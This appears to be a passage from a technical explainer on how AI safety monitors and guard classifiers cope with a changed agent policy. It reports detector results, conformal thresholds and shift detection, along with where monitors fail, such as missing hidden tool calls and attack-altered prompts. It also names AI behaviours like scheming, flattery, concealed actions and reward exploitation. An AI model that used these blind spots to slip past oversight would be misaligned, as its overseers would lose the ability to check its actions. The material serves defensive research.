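Pseudo-labelling uses a rule to label new data automatically. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) applied it to a reward model whose policy had already been trained with PPO. For each instruction, they drew 10 responses from the policy and used a language model to group those with the same meaning. If the largest group was big enough, they paired its highest-scoring response with a random response from outside the group and labelled the first as better. They added these pairs to the human comparisons, refitted the reward model with the usual loss and trained a new policy.

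The method assumes that the most common answer is the best one. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. It fails when the policy makes the same mistake most of the time, which may well happen if the policy has learned to exploit its reward model. If 7 out of 10 responses contain the same flattering falsehood, the method labels one of those 7 as the better response.

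Lang and colleagues reported modest gains over PPO. On AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 chat instructions, the simulated win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2%, and the win rate according to human judges rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. Each figure has a sampling error of nearly 2 points.

A variant without pseudo-labels reached 49.1% in the simulated test. It trained the reward model's representation to keep the information that two responses to the same prompt have in common. This is an odd objective for a reward model, which has to tell such responses apart.

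The results did not replicate well in a second laboratory. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code, so they wrote their own version. It did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons, including summarisation with Pythia 1B, where it averaged 57.1% against PPO's 62.9% and varied widely between runs. A good summary can take many forms, so the most common one is not necessarily the best.

A safety team might instead use the old monitor to label the new agent's actions, then retrain the monitor on its most confident labels. In the three-action example, the monitor is always wrong about access changes. If it is also confident about them, retraining would reinforce the mistake.

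### Detecting unfamiliar conversations

The developer can also accept that the monitor will be wrong about some new behaviour and try to find out when. An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much an input differs from the training data. It can learn from the old data alone, and a stronger model or a person can then review whatever it flags.

Most guard models have seen so many kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can't easily find one that is new to them. For *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations that left out certain known failures. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the guard models on seven of these failures.

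Four of the test sets change the prompts as well as the responses. They contain jailbreaks, false claims about tools that are missing or have failed, tool calls the assistant hides from the user, and insecure code. The other three keep the same kind of prompt as the training data and change only the responses, which show scheming, extreme flattery or attempts to control the user. These three are the closest to a change of policy, although the researchers wrote or generated them to show particular failures rather than collecting them from a new model's ordinary use.

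The researchers tested two main detectors. The first uses Mahalanobis distance. It records the guard model's final-layer activations z at the last token of each safe training conversation and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The distance of a new conversation is

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean, relative to the normal variation in that direction. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, independent direction, a point 10 units from the mean has a distance of 1 if it lies along the first direction and 10 if it lies along the second.

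The second detector uses perplexity, which is higher when a text is more surprising to a language model. The researchers trained a language model to predict the safe conversations token by token. If the model gives every token of a new conversation a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Because perplexity averages over the text, the detector can miss a short anomaly. If 5 tokens out of 200 have a probability of 0.001 and the rest have a probability of one half, the perplexity rises only from 2 to 2.3.

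Feng and colleagues combined the detectors with the guard model by adding λ times the detector's score to the guard's. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the new failures. They set every threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B.

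| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (responses only) | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Flattery (responses only) | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
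| Controlling (responses only) | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model already caught 91%. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rose from 31% to 38% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both detectors. On the three sets that change only the responses, it rose from 57% to 67% with both detectors.

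The detectors helped least where the guard model was weakest. A monitor that flagged conversations at random would catch 1% in each set, and the guard model caught fewer than that on missing tools and insecure code. The best combination caught under 10% of the hidden tool calls, so a developer could not rely on it to catch an agent that conceals its actions.

Other ways of using the old data more fully gave mixed results. Taking the highest score from five guard models did not help because the five made nearly the same judgements. Making the guard model bigger helped, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard with both detectors had slightly better average recall (36.7%) than a 32-billion-parameter guard alone (36.0%).

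### The cost of flagging harmless novelty

An unfamiliar action may be safe. To measure false alarms caused by unfamiliarity, Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language that the detectors' training data did not cover.

| Monitor | Average recall | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
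| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering recall. This still takes a few labels, because someone has to confirm that the examples are harmless. The remaining rate is still high. If a new agent took 10,000 harmless but unfamiliar actions a day, a 7.6% rate would cause 760 unnecessary reviews a day, compared with 9,840 at the original rate.

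Perplexity looks like the better first choice for a change of policy. On the three sets that change only the responses, it had slightly higher average recall than Mahalanobis distance (64% versus 63%), and it caused about a ninth as many false alarms on Swahili. But the benchmark has no set of harmless responses from a new model, which a developer would most need to predict the false-alarm rate after an update.

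### Setting a new threshold

If the monitor still ranks the new policy's actions correctly, it may need only a new threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to choose one with a statistical guarantee. The monitor checks a response as the model writes it and raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below the threshold.

Conformal risk control uses n labelled safe responses. It picks the highest threshold λ for which

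n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R̂(λ) is the share of those n responses that the monitor would flag and ε is the permitted false-alarm rate. With 999 safe responses and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. With fewer than 99, no threshold meets the condition. The guarantee is that the false-alarm rate on future responses is at most ε on average over possible calibration sets, so any particular set may give a somewhat higher rate.

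The second method requires the rate to stay below ε with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. With the same 999 responses, it allows only three flags, which reduces recall somewhat. Schirmer and colleagues suggest it for cases where a single violation would have serious consequences.

Both methods kept false alarms within the limit in tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. The share of failures they caught depended on the underlying score. It was close to 100% with a detector trained for the dataset being tested but stayed below 80% when Llama Guard scored conversations from another source.

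These guarantees assume that the calibration data and the future data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. A new policy breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, the new agent's longer commands score higher, so a threshold with a formal guarantee on the old agent could still flag 30% of the new agent's harmless commands.

If harmful actions are rare, the developer can reset the false-alarm rate to about 1% without labels by choosing the threshold that flags 1% of all the new agent's logged actions. This works because almost all of those actions are harmless. In the example where the new agent's scores fall by 20 points, this threshold catches all the harmful commands that the old threshold misses.

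This works only if the monitor still scores harmful actions above harmless ones and the share of actions that are harmful is below the alarm limit. If 5% of the new agent's actions were harmful, flagging 1% of them could catch at most a fifth of the harmful ones. The developer would see the expected number of alarms whether or not these conditions held.

### Estimating the shift from unlabelled data

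In principle, importance weights can extend conformal guarantees to new data. Leong (2026) tested this on four prompt classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Each classifier gives a set of plausible labels, and a conformal threshold should make the set contain the true label 90% of the time. If the set contains both labels or neither, the classifier abstains, and a person or another model can decide.

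On reworded harmful prompts, this coverage fell from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 91% to 39.5% for a smaller classifier, DeBERTa. Leong then estimated importance weights without labels by training a simple classifier on the safety classifier's embeddings to tell old inputs from new ones. An old example that resembles the new inputs gets a high weight. Reweighting raised DeBERTa's coverage to 78.5% but barely improved the other three classifiers.

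The method failed because Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and there were only a few hundred examples, which let the simple classifier separate old from new perfectly. Every old example then received the minimum weight, 0.1, so the weighting had no corrective effect. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which normally suggests that the old data represent the new data well, but here it only reflected the equal weights.

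Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions corrected the estimate in the cases Leong tested. On public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. This coverage is not guaranteed. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the labels changed along with the wording. Leong also did not measure how often the classifiers abstained by returning both labels, which always counts as correct.

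Developers can at least use unlabelled scores to detect that something has changed. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. In 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic came from several sources instead of one, but setting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

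The detector fails when the monitor's errors leave its scores looking normal. Leong fed it 22 harmful prompts that an attack had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The detector missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because most of the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. If a new agent's harmful commands get the same low scores as its harmless ones, this kind of detector will miss the change too.
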